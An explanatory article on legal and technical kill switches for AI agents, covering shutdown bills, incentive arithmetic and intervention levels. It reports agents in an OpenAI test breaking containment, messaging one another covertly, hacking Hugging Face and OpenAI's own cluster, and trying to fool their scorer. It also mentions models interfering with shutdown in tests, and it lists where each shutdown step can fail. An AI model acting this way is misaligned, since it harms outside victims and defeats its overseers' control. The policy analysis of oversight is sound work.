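# Regulator-held kill switches for AI agents

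## What does it mean for a regulator to hold the off switch?

A regulator-held kill switch for artificial intelligence is an arrangement that lets a public authority, and not only the company running an AI system, have that system slowed, restricted or stopped. The switch can be any means prepared in advance for doing this quickly, through software, hardware, a network connection or the power supply. The idea comes from industry, where refineries and chemical plants have long had automatic systems that halt a process when conditions become hazardous (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026, *AI Kill Switches*). It is harder to apply to AI. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that a factory has one big switch for all its machines, while for AI the switch is "a little bit more of an aspiration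 than a reality."

One emergency lawmakers have in mind is loss of control, in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI system. Another is misuse, in which the system works as its makers intended but someone uses it to cause harm.

### Models, copies and agents

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called model weights, which a company produces by training. The file does nothing until a computer runs it. Running a trained model to produce outputs is called inference, and one set of weights can serve many users at once. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) calls a single running copy an "instance", which is roughly one user's session with its own history. Two instances of the same model can behave quite differently because their users gave them different instructions, an attacker hijacked one of them, or one malfunctioned.

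An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through software tools, accounts or machines, with little step-by-step human direction. The line between a chatbot and an agent is partly a matter of convention. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, counted a product as an agent only if it could work with minimal oversight, make at least three tool calls by itself in pursuit of a broad goal, change things in its surroundings, and handle vague instructions. An agent includes the model, the program that calls the model repeatedly, the stored notes, and the passwords and permissions that let the model's outputs have effects.

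These parts are separate in Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched on 8 September 2026. The model is Muse Spark. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), each user gets a virtual machine in the cloud, which is a simulated computer with its own browser, isolated from other users' machines. It holds the agent, the user's data and the credentials for any services the user has connected. If a user asks Muse to sell a car or book a trip, the agent opens web pages, fills in forms, sends email from the user's account and pays through the payment company Stripe. It keeps working after the user closes the app. A separate program on the same machine must approve anything the agent sends to the internet, and it asks the user for permission when needed.

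Such an agent can be stopped at several points. The user can disconnect an email account, which removes one of the agent's tools. Meta could presumably switch off one virtual machine, which would end one agent. If Meta stopped inference on Muse Spark, no agent that depends on the model could take a new step, but emails already sent and purchases already made would stand.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse agents in the six weeks since the launch (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). A quarter of them use their agents daily, so the number of agents running at any moment is probably smaller than the number of accounts. Many agents running at once, often as copies of one model, form an agent population.

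A population can also span several companies. Nearly all of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues examined rely on three families of models: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The developer, the company that trains a model, is often not the deployer, the company or person that puts the model or agent to use. HubSpot, a business software firm, sells agents that run only on OpenAI's models, and HubSpot's customers decide which events trigger those agents. OpenAI could cut off the model behind all of them, but it could not easily tell what each agent was doing for which customer.

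If a model is open-weight, meaning its developer has published the weights, anyone with enough computing power can run it on their own or rented hardware. Chan and colleagues call this a decentralized setting. The developer cannot switch off copies that other people run.

Outsiders can't easily see this structure. According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a website under attack from an agent can observe the accounts and network addresses in use, but these don't identify the model's vendor, the session, or the account behind it. When experimental OpenAI models broke into the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the attack traffic gave Hugging Face no standard way to identify OpenAI and ask it to intervene. Hugging Face could still stop particular harmful actions without knowing which deployment had produced them.

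### Capability, authority and execution

People often conflate three things when they talk about a kill switch. Shutdown capability is the technical ability to stop a system. Shutdown authority is the legal power to decide that the system must stop. Execution is carrying out that decision, for example by cutting inference, closing accounts or pulling a cable, and then checking that nothing is still running. A factory worker who stops a press because a colleague's sleeve is caught in it combines all three in one action.

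Different parties can hold the knowledge, legal power and technical control needed to stop an AI agent. Feldgoise and colleagues use the term "intervention owner" for whoever has technical control at a given level, from the chips up to the network, and note that this may not be the developer. A data-centre operator can disconnect a building full of machines while knowing little about the agents running on them. A ministry may have good intelligence about a dangerous agent and the legal power to act on it, but no access to the hardware. Whoever issues an order must therefore work out where the incident originates, which measure would halt it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to reach them.

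Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial" where a company controls the servers, since cutting the power or the network connection may be enough. He thought a global cutoff would be almost impossible. Nitzberg focused instead on the people who would have to decide whether to pull the lever, potentially before they had all the information.

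Being able to stop an agent also doesn't mean being able to see what it is doing. Meta plans a version of Muse in which only the user holds the key to the encrypted virtual machine, so that the company cannot read its contents. Meta could presumably still turn the machine off, but it would have less information for deciding whether to do so.

### Throttling, suspending and shutting down

An off switch can have settings between on and off. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill now before Congress, lists measures of increasing severity, an approach known as graduated response.

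Throttling a system means slowing or rationing it, for instance by lowering the rate of inference, admitting fewer users or allotting it less computing power. A company can also disable a single capability, so that a personal agent might still answer questions but no longer make payments. Suspending a system, or one account's access to it, means halting it with the expectation that it will resume. Shutting a system down means ending its operation until someone makes a fresh decision to restart it. The bill defines neither suspending nor shutting down, so the distinction rests on ordinary usage, and a company and a regulator could disagree about which one an order called for. Shutting a system down does not mean deleting it, since a company under an order would have to preserve the model weights, both to make a restart possible and to keep evidence for investigators.

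Stopping an agent at a bad moment can itself cause harm. Engineers use the term "safe state" for a condition in which they can leave a stopped system without causing further harm. The result may be only a nuisance if an agent halts after booking a flight but before booking the hotel, but it could be much worse if the agent halts halfway through reconfiguring a hospital's network. For this reason, the measures listed in the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives include moving dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version of the model.

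### Four arrangements

The law can distribute capability, authority and execution in four main ways, listed here in order of increasing public power.

| Arrangement | Who must be able to stop the system | Who can decide on a stop | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary stop | No one, as far as the law is concerned | The developer | The developer |
| Capability duty | The developer | The developer | The developer |
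| Shutdown order | The developer | The developer or a public authority | The developer |
| Direct control | A public authority or its agent | A public authority | The authority or its agent |

Under a voluntary stop, a developer shuts its system down if it has built the means and chooses to use them. The House bill's sponsors say this is the current situation in the United States because no law requires the makers of the most powerful models to keep a working ability to intervene (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The controls that companies provide vary. Staufer and colleagues found documentation of a pause or stop control for 20 of the 30 products they surveyed. They found no such documentation for four others that carry out tasks autonomously, and on some business platforms the only options are to stop every agent or withdraw the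 whole deployment. These findings come from public documents from 2025 and concern controls for users. Companies may also have undocumented internal controls, so the survey provides little evidence about whether developers could halt a whole population of agents.

A capability duty requires the developer to have a switch but lets the developer decide whether to use it. Similarly, the law requires manufacturers to fit cars with brakes but lets drivers judge when to use them.

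A shutdown order gives a public authority a say in that judgment. Officials issue a binding instruction, and the company's own staff carry it out. The House bill combines such a power with a capability duty, which is sensible because an order achieves little if the company is unable to obey it.

Direct control would let a regulator shut down the machines without the company's cooperation. In one version that Nitzberg sketched to Hall, each data-centre chip would need to receive a message from the authorities every minute to keep operating. Officials could shut the chips down by no longer sending the message, but a broken connection would also shut them down.

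The 2026 debate is mainly about whether to add shutdown orders to a capability duty. Under such orders, the regulator would decide on a shutdown and the company would carry it out, so the phrase "regulator-held" is loose. It fits direct control exactly, but the House bill would not give the regulator that control.

### SB 1047 and the return of the idea

The best-known attempt to require developers to be able to shut down their models was California's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill, and the legislature passed it at the end of August 2024. It applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million, and to certain expensive modifications of them. Before starting to train such a model, a developer would have had to "implement the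 capability to promptly enact a full shutdown."

The California Legislature defined a full shutdown as stopping the training of the model, the operation of the model where the developer controls it, and the operation of all derivatives that the developer controls. The limit to what the developer controls spared developers the impossible duty of recalling copies that other people had downloaded, but it also left those copies running. Operators of large computing clusters would also have had to be able to shut down the resources that a customer was using to train or run models, which might have stopped some of those copies.

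The developer would have decided when to shut a model down. It would have had to write down the conditions for a shutdown in advance and take into account the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. California's Attorney General could have sued over violations and asked a court for an injunction, so a judge might eventually have ordered a company to withdraw a model. No agency would have had a standing power to order a shutdown in an emergency.

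Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security," since smaller, specialized ones might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system worked in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data. He did not criticize the shutdown duty, and he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. The House bill of 2026 is open to the same objection about size, because it also uses a threshold of $100 million in computing costs.

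The idea returned to prominence in the summer of 2026. The draft of the House bill is dated 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged its models' part in it on 21 July, two days before the sponsors announced the bill, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026). The break-in became the bill's best-known example, but drafting had begun before it was disclosed. The sponsors also cited the Commerce Department's use of an export law to force two Anthropic models offline.

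Interest grew again in September, when an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned over the risk of human extinction and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress. Hall reported that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, then suggested mandatory kill switches. On 18 September, two years after his veto, Newsom signed an executive order that gave an expert committee two months to propose ways to strengthen California's AI safety laws. *Newsom signs executive order to consider AI regulation* (Wright, 2026) reports that a kill-switch requirement was among the proposals the committee was to consider.

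## Why not leave shutdown to the developers?

A capability duty leaves the decision to stop a system with the company that built it. This has considerable advantages, because the developer has the engineers, the logs and the controls, and can act without first explaining the problem to an official. The main argument for also giving a public authority a say is that the developer may have too little incentive to stop a system, since it bears the losses from stopping it while much of the harm this might prevent would fall on other people.

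### The incentive argument

Suppose a company learns that its agents may have a dangerous fault. If it keeps them running, there is some chance *p* of a disaster that would cost it *L*. If it stops them, it is sure to lose *C* through refunds, lost sales and annoyed customers. A company that considers only its own finances will stop them when the expected loss from a disaster, *p* × *L*, is greater than *C*.

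To illustrate the rule with invented figures, suppose stopping would cost the developer $50 million and a disaster would cost it $500 million in damages, repairs and lost business. The developer will stop once the chance of disaster passes 10%. Stopping also hurts customers who relied on the agents, so suppose it costs society $200 million in total. But the disaster would do $10 billion of damage, most of it to people who have nothing to do with the company, so stopping is worthwhile for society once the chance of disaster passes 2%.

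At probabilities between 2% and 10%, then, even a careful and honest developer carries on when it ought to stop. At 5%, its expected loss from continuing is $25 million, half of what stopping would cost it. Society's expected loss from continuing is $500 million, against $200 million for stopping, so a sensible business decision leaves society as a whole $300 million worse off on average.

In the example, the developer's threshold for stopping is five times too high because it bears a quarter of the social cost of stopping but only a twentieth of the social loss from a disaster. If it bore a quarter of both, it would stop at exactly the right point, however large the disaster.

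Competition further raises the level of risk at which a developer will stop its agents. Customers who can't use one company's agents will try a rival's, and some will stay there. If that pushes the developer's cost of stopping up to $150 million, it will wait until the chance of disaster passes 30%. Society's cost doesn't rise, because those customers get the service elsewhere. A shutdown order that covered every developer with the same fault would remove the penalty for stopping first, but an order against one company would not.

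A company close to bankruptcy has even less reason to shut down an agent. If it has $60 million left, it can't lose more than that however large the disaster, so it will keep the agent running until the chance of a disaster passes 83%.

Regulators have incentives too, and these can lead them to stop agents too often. Officials who let a disaster happen face hearings and bad press, but few people will blame them for the useful work lost when they stop agents. Suppose a regulator gives full weight to the $10 billion of harm but only a tenth of the proper weight to the $200 million cost of stopping. It will order a stop whenever the chance of disaster exceeds 0.2%. At 1%, it would impose that $200 million cost to avoid an expected loss of $100 million.

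| Who decides (illustrative figures) | Cost of stopping they count | Loss from disaster they count | They stop above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | $200 million | $10 billion | 2% |
| Developer | $50 million | $500 million | 10% |
| Developer whose rivals keep running | $150 million | $500 million | 30% |
| Developer with $60 million left | $50 million | $60 million | 83% |
| Regulator that fears blame | $20 million | $10 billion | 0.2% |

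Handing the decision to such a regulator would replace one error with another. On these figures, the regulator's worst mistake is to stop when the chance of disaster is barely above 0.2%, which wastes about $180 million. The ordinary developer's worst mistake is to carry on when the chance is just under 10%, at an expected cost of about $800 million. The regulator's mistake costs less, but the regulator might make it many times over, because small risks turn up much more often than large ones.

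### Slow, unable or compromised

The arithmetic assumes that somebody knows the chance of a disaster, but a company and a government may estimate it very differently when looking at the same fault. This happened in June 2026, when the US government forced two Anthropic models offline. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that the government's side thought a tester had bypassed one model's safeguards and turned it into something like a cyber weapon, while Anthropic thought the tester had found a few minor, known flaws. An outside authority can settle such a disagreement, though it may decide wrongly.

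A developer may also be willing to stop a system but unable to. It may never have built a way to do so, its engineers may have left during a bankruptcy, or intruders may have taken over its controls. These are better arguments for requiring developers to maintain the ability to shut systems down, or for ensuring that someone outside the company can do so, than for a shutdown order that the company could not obey.

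Finally, a developer may not know that anything is wrong. This was OpenAI's position for most of July 2026.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well AI models can find and exploit flaws in software. To see the models' full ability, it had switched off some of the safeguards used in its products. Most of the agents that caused the trouble ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, without open access to the internet.

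METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behavior with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in tests that began around 8 July. Roughly 1,200 of them found a way to write to one another, and by 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Some of the tasks were impossible to solve as intended, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer. No person told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and they did so mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked.

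OpenAI had several early chances to notice what its agents were doing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in late May one of the company's teams saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym, but the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the run, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. After an outage on 4 July, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of an internal service. They took the service offline, closed the routes they knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July. The leaders overseeing the response did not yet realize that agents had been communicating on a large scale.

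The attack on Hugging Face's systems began on 11 July. The company's own AI-assisted monitoring detected it, and staff cut off the agents' access on 13 July. Hugging Face still could not name the model behind the attack when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. Chance may also have helped the company, since METR found that a large share of the agents' runs, including those of every central coordinator it identified, had ended early on 12 July for reasons it could not establish.

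OpenAI staff began stopping the tests on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. The alert that prompted them concerned OpenAI's own network, where agents had by then gained administrator access to a research cluster. The next day, staff compared stolen credentials with Hugging Face and realized that both companies were probably investigating the same intruders. OpenAI reports that by 23 July it had shut down all the work that it knew of involving that family of models, and that on 29 July it found and shut down one more little-used version. Hugging Face ended the attack about two days after it began, while OpenAI took eight days from the start of the attack to begin stopping its own agents and eighteen to finish.

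OpenAI supplied most of the dates on its side. METR's team spent six days on the company's premises at its invitation, took no payment apart from free use of its models, and examined about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work. OpenAI set the period under review and could remove non-public information from the published text. The investigators also agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or its response. Their work is therefore good evidence of how many agents there were and how they behaved, but it provides little evidence of how well OpenAI handled them.

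The incident is only indirect evidence for outside shutdown authority. Stopping an internal test costs a developer little compared with withdrawing a product, so OpenAI had no strong financial reason to let this one run. Its staff seem to have let it run because they did not understand what they were seeing. Commercial pressure may have influenced the company's earlier decision about how much monitoring its tests needed, but that is a guess. Even a regulator with the power to order a shutdown could not have used it between 11 and 13 July, because nobody had yet worked out whose agents were responsible.

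Better monitoring would have made more difference. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it had not applied them to these tests. OpenAI calculates that the current version of these monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company has since told responders to pause any activity that triggers one of its most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It wants to automate such shutdowns eventually.

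OpenAI was not the only company to make such a mistake, though a defender of voluntary control could say these changes show that it learned from its own. Anthropic and Meta have also had models hack other companies during security testing, according to a news report republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office as *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026).

### Do developers know best?

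A fair argument for leaving the decision to developers is that no outsider knows a system as well as the people who built it. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, grants the general point that regulators often lack the information they need to weigh complicated trade-offs, a problem he associates with the economist Friedrich Hayek.

METR's experience supports this. Its specialist staff had OpenAI's cooperation, but they still had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they described as often unreliable, and they could not run the main model involved. For investigations of this kind, METR wants much more access, including the ability to run every model concerned, complete transcripts and interviews with staff (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). An official with a few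 hours to decide would have less information than METR had and would depend heavily on what the developer chose to share.

But the right people in a company may not understand the information it holds. One OpenAI team had seen the warning signs in May, and the leaders handling the July outage did not understand their significance. A developer also lacks information that others have. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement by 16 July, three days before OpenAI's decisive alert, so public authorities had the victim's account while OpenAI had its records of the June and July warnings. An authority that received both might have connected them sooner. This supports requiring developers to report serious incidents, and letting someone who sees several companies' reports ask for a stop. It gives weaker support to letting officials overrule engineers about how a model works.

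### Liability, insurance and reputation

If the problem is that developers bear too little of the harm, the law could make them bear more. In the illustrative example, a developer that expected to pay $2.5 billion after a disaster, instead of $500 million, would stop at a 2% risk of disaster, which is where society would want it to stop. Liability for the full $10 billion would make it stop too early, at 0.5%, because it would count all of the harm but only its own share of the cost of stopping.

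OpenAI has faced this kind of pressure. A coalition of state attorneys general accused it of an "inability or unwillingness" to ensure its products are safe, according to the Iowa Attorney General, and Alabama opened an investigation. On 16 November 2026, California sued the company, alleging that it had endangered the public by developing advanced AI without adequate safeguards (ABC News, *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards*, 2026).

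Concern for its reputation may have moved OpenAI faster than the courts did. In August the company, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, said it would slow the development of its models while it overhauled its research systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). It paused part of the training of models it planned to release, and its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold at the end of the month. OpenAI described the cost and delay to its research as significant. This suggests that it will at least sometimes stop without an order. But it acted after a public embarrassment, and a shutdown is meant to happen before the harm.

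Liability can prevent harm, because a company that foresees a lawsuit will take more care. It works badly when the possible loss exceeds the company's assets, when money cannot repair the harm, or when the victims cannot trace the agent that harmed them. On 16 July, for example, Hugging Face did not know whom to sue.

Insurance would help with the first of these problems. An insurer can pay out more than a small developer owns, and it has good reason to charge less to companies that can stop their systems quickly. But policies have limits, and victims are again unprotected against losses above them. Insurance can also weaken a developer's incentive to shut down a system, because the insurer would pay for a disaster, unless the policy requires a shutdown when certain warning signs appear.

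Liability and insurance therefore suit frequent, moderate harms with an identifiable culprit. The case for an emergency power is strongest for rare disasters that no company or insurer could pay for.

### Innovation and brakes

Some people in the industry warn that new rules could slow development and put the United States at a disadvantage to China, according to the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows*. The *AI Kill Switch Act* gives some reason for this worry. Its co-author, Representative Ted Lieu, says that the bill as now written would not affect open-weight models. It would therefore burden American companies that keep their weights private, but not open-weight models such as Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

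Legislating too soon is also risky. Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic expected AI to become dangerous but could not tell how. It feared that laws written then would impose pointless paperwork and miss the real risks, so it supported only transparency rules, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests.

The bill's supporters reply that developers can move faster when they can control their agents. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," says Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, in a statement published by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. He predicts that developers who can monitor and shut down their agents will release products faster, enter markets where mistakes are more serious, and win customers from competitors who can't. Lieu made a narrower claim to CNBC, saying that the bill would not slow companies down in building their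 models, and compared it to crash testing for cars.

Beall gives no figures to support this prediction. It is plausible for shutdown capability, because a hospital would rather buy an agent that its supplier can stop. That preference gives developers a reason to build good controls without a law, but buyers can't easily inspect a supplier's controls. A common legal standard could save them from having to take the supplier's word.

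The comparison is less helpful for shutdown authority, because drivers work their own brakes. The same hospital might hesitate to depend on an agent that officials could switch off for reasons unrelated to it. How much it should worry depends on how predictable the officials are. Governments can intervene without a law written for the purpose, as the US government did in June. *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, an essay in Just Security, treats that improvised intervention as further evidence that a more stable system of regulation is needed. If officials are going to stop models anyway, businesses may prefer a known procedure.

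### A developer who accepts the power

By June 2026 Amodei had concluded that transparency was no longer enough. His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose ability to find weaknesses in software had alarmed governments and banks. He now wants the United States to regulate the most powerful AI models somewhat as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft.

Amodei's essay proposes mandatory testing by a qualified third party for models above a certain level of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. If the results showed unacceptable risks, the government could "block or deter" the model's deployment. He would limit this power to those four risks and add protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Two days after he published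 the essay, the government ordered his company to restrict two of its models, without any such procedure.

Amodei's plan would let the authorities reverse a model's release as well as block it, which would cover models already in use. But they would act after an outside assessment, which takes time, so the plan differs from an emergency shutdown order. It is better suited to a model that fails its tests than to a population of agents that suddenly starts misbehaving.

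Still, the head of a leading developer accepts that someone else should sometimes make the final decision. One possible reason follows from the incentive argument: a company that fears losing customers if it stops first could benefit from a rule that also binds its rivals. A less generous explanation is that large companies can afford mandatory testing more easily than small ones, although the computing threshold would exempt many small developers.

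### What voters say

Lieu's office, citing the AI Policy Institute, reports that 86% of voters support requiring a guaranteed ability to shut AI systems down. The figure probably comes from the institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June with a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points. *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (Cawley, 2026) says a guaranteed "off" switch was among the measures covered in the institute's report.

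The AI Policy Institute is close to the campaign for the bill. Beall, whose AI Policy Network supports the bill, called the institute's results "our polling" in *New Polling*, the institute's release about an earlier survey. The 86% figure, as Lieu's office describes it, is about whether developers must have a switch. It doesn't show that voters want the government to decide when to use the switch. Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI, who backs the bill, does say that Americans overwhelmingly support giving the government that power.

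Pollsters with no evident stake in the bill have also found wide support for regulation in general. In a Fox News poll described in Balara's *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026), nearly eight in ten registered voters thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. In a July survey of 5,154 adults, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*. In 2025 the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation asked 1,202 adults about five regulatory proposals before Congress. Majorities in both parties favoured all five, even though respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation.

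In a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine *The Argument*, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Jain discusses the poll in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*.

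## How could a whole population of agents be stopped?

An AI agent needs a model to produce its next step, accounts and tools to act through, computers to run on, a network to carry its messages, and electricity. Removing any of these stops or at least limits the agent. Feldgoise and colleagues, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, call the places where someone can step in "intervention levels". Each level has surgical and blunt measures. A network operator can block one address or cut the connections between many, and a data-centre operator can disconnect a single chip or the whole building. Blunt measures are more likely to catch every agent in a population, but they also interrupt more work unrelated to the incident.

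The speeds in this table are rough estimates of how long a stop takes once whoever controls the level knows what to stop and has decided to stop it.

| Level | Who controls it | What a stop ends | Likely speed | What else stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model and inference | The developer, or whoever hosts the model | Every agent that depends on the model on those servers | Minutes | Every other product that uses the model there |
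| Accounts and credentials | The deployer, the cloud provider and each service the agent logs in to | One agent's or one customer's access | Minutes for one account, days for hundreds of services | Legitimate work under the same login |
| Tools and payments | The deployer, the tool's maker, payment companies | One kind of action, such as spending money | Minutes | Other users, if the maker withdraws the tool |
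| Cloud and chips | The cloud or data-centre operator | Everything on the chosen machines | Minutes to hours | Other customers' work on those machines |
| Network | Internet carriers, exchanges, data-centre operators | The agent's contact with the outside world | Minutes for one address, days for every route into a building | Other traffic on the same connections |
| Electricity | The utility or grid operator | Everything in the building, once backup power runs out | Hours to days | The building's other tenants |

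An order to "shut down the system" could mean stopping one customer's agents, every agent on one version of a model, or the model itself, so the order has to specify which. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complains that lawmakers have not made clear what a kill switch would shut off.

### Models, accounts and tools

Stopping inference is usually the quickest way to halt a large population of agents. One company can do it with its own controls, and it works even on agents that nobody has individually identified. But it also stops agents that are behaving well. If a few hundred of the 10 million Muse agents were misbehaving, switching off their model would leave every other user without an agent too.

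An operator can stop agents more precisely by blocking their credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let software into a service. MuleSoft, a software business owned by Salesforce, sells a product named Agent Kill Switch, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). An operator can use it to halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and the product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft promises that the stop will hold even if the agent tries to evade it, but this is a seller's claim about its own product, which presumably covers only the agents a customer has connected to it.

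A company can also leave agents running but remove one capability, such as making payments. Meta could disable Muse's connection to Stripe for every agent at once, or Stripe could refuse the payments if it could tell which ones came from agents. Stopping payments helps against agents that defraud people or rent computers, but it does little against agents that break into systems without spending money.

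These measures prevent further actions but don't repair the damage from earlier ones. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI Kill Switches Won’t Solve the Rogue AI Problem* (2026), which opposes rushing into mandatory kill switches, cites the Hugging Face incident as an example. Besides stopping its agents, OpenAI had to revoke credentials, rebuild compromised systems, restrict internet access and quarantine the model's weights. A shutdown would not have secured the outside systems the agents had already reached.

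### Machines and networks

A cloud provider can switch off rented machines without the developer's help, which is useful when the developer has gone bankrupt or lost control of its own systems. But the provider may know only which customer is paying for the machines. Because a large model runs across many machines at once, the provider may have to choose between stopping too few of them and stopping everything the customer rents.

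Special chips could give operators finer control. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that would work only with a valid authorization. Versions of the technology exist, but the think tank says engineers would need to harden them against sophisticated tampering, and countries with advanced chips would have to agree to build the mechanism into all those chips. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists related measures, including limits on the connections between chips and ways of classifying a data centre's work from outside measurements. Such measurements might show that a data centre was running a large model, but probably not what the model's agents were doing.

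The Center for Data Innovation objects that any remote shutdown mechanism would attract hackers. Access controls reduce that risk but don't remove it, and the switch's operators would also need a way to recognize a forged order. The objection applies to software controls as well as chips, but a flaw in a chip would be harder to fix once millions were in use.

A network operator can easily block one known address. Isolating a whole building is much harder, because it may connect to the internet through several carriers and through exchanges where networks meet, and each connection may belong to a different company.

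The right measure also depends on the incident. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that blocking a network address or restricting access to the model could be enough against a criminal who misuses a commercial model. If an agent has escaped from a contained environment without its deployer noticing, responders may need several broader measures at once, and many more companies would have to cooperate.

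### A ladder of six steps

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, lists responses to an out-of-control AI in order of escalation and gives a reason why each might fail.

1. The developer or deployer detects the problem. It may not notice if the system conceals its activity or nobody is watching carefully enough.
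2. The developer or cloud provider disconnects the agent from the network or revokes its credentials. The agent may have access that no human knows about.
3. The developer shuts down the model. Copies may already be running on hardware it does not control.
4. The data-centre operator shuts down the building. The operator may be unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and getting a court order takes time.
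5. Network companies disconnect the building under compulsion. Officials would have to reach many private firms without missing a route, using legal powers that are untested, ill-suited or both.
6. The utility or grid operator cuts the electricity. Backup power may keep the building running, or the agent may have access to computers abroad.

Cutting the power comes last because it is the most disruptive and least precise step. It becomes relevant when developers are unwilling or unable to act, when the AI has compromised their systems, or when people can't agree quickly enough that the situation is out of control. Colgan and colleagues warn that these failures might not be independent, since a capable system could help cause them by deceiving or persuading the people in charge. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) notes that some models have interfered with shutdown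 in tests.

The white paper illustrates the problem with an invented case. A mid-sized firm licenses a closed model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in a colocation data centre, where many companies rent space. The license limits what the firm may build and sell, but it gives the model's developer no control over the adapted agent or its hardware. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into the systems of a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospitals, and starts extracting money from them. The firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong, and nobody has a full list of the accounts the agent can use.

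Colgan and colleagues invented an emergency of moderate severity, because officials might disregard the legal obstacles if civilization were threatened. The agent in their scenario is dangerous and runs on hardware that investigators could identify.

### Why authorities can't just pull the plug

Colgan and colleagues conclude that if officials decided to cut the power to such an agent tomorrow, "neither federal nor state officials could swiftly do so within the law." They identify three main kinds of obstacle: finding the agent, overcoming its backup power and establishing the legal authority to act.

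Finding the right building is hard because running a model takes far less computing power than training it. The places that could run a dangerous agent are therefore smaller, more numerous and less visible than the giant sites used for training. A utility can see how much electricity a building uses, but not whose agents are running inside. If a population is spread over 50 buildings, officials need to find all 50 to stop it.

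Backup power exists to keep a data centre running when the grid fails. In two recent events that the white paper examines, data centres lost their grid connection and kept running. Hale (2026) reported in *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave* that, in July 2026, the department told data centres on the East Coast to run on their backup generators, leaving more grid power for air conditioning. Combs (2026) reported in *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* that another emergency order, in October, let an electricity distributor direct large customers to backup power if necessary. These orders can take a data centre off the grid, but they are meant to keep its computers running.

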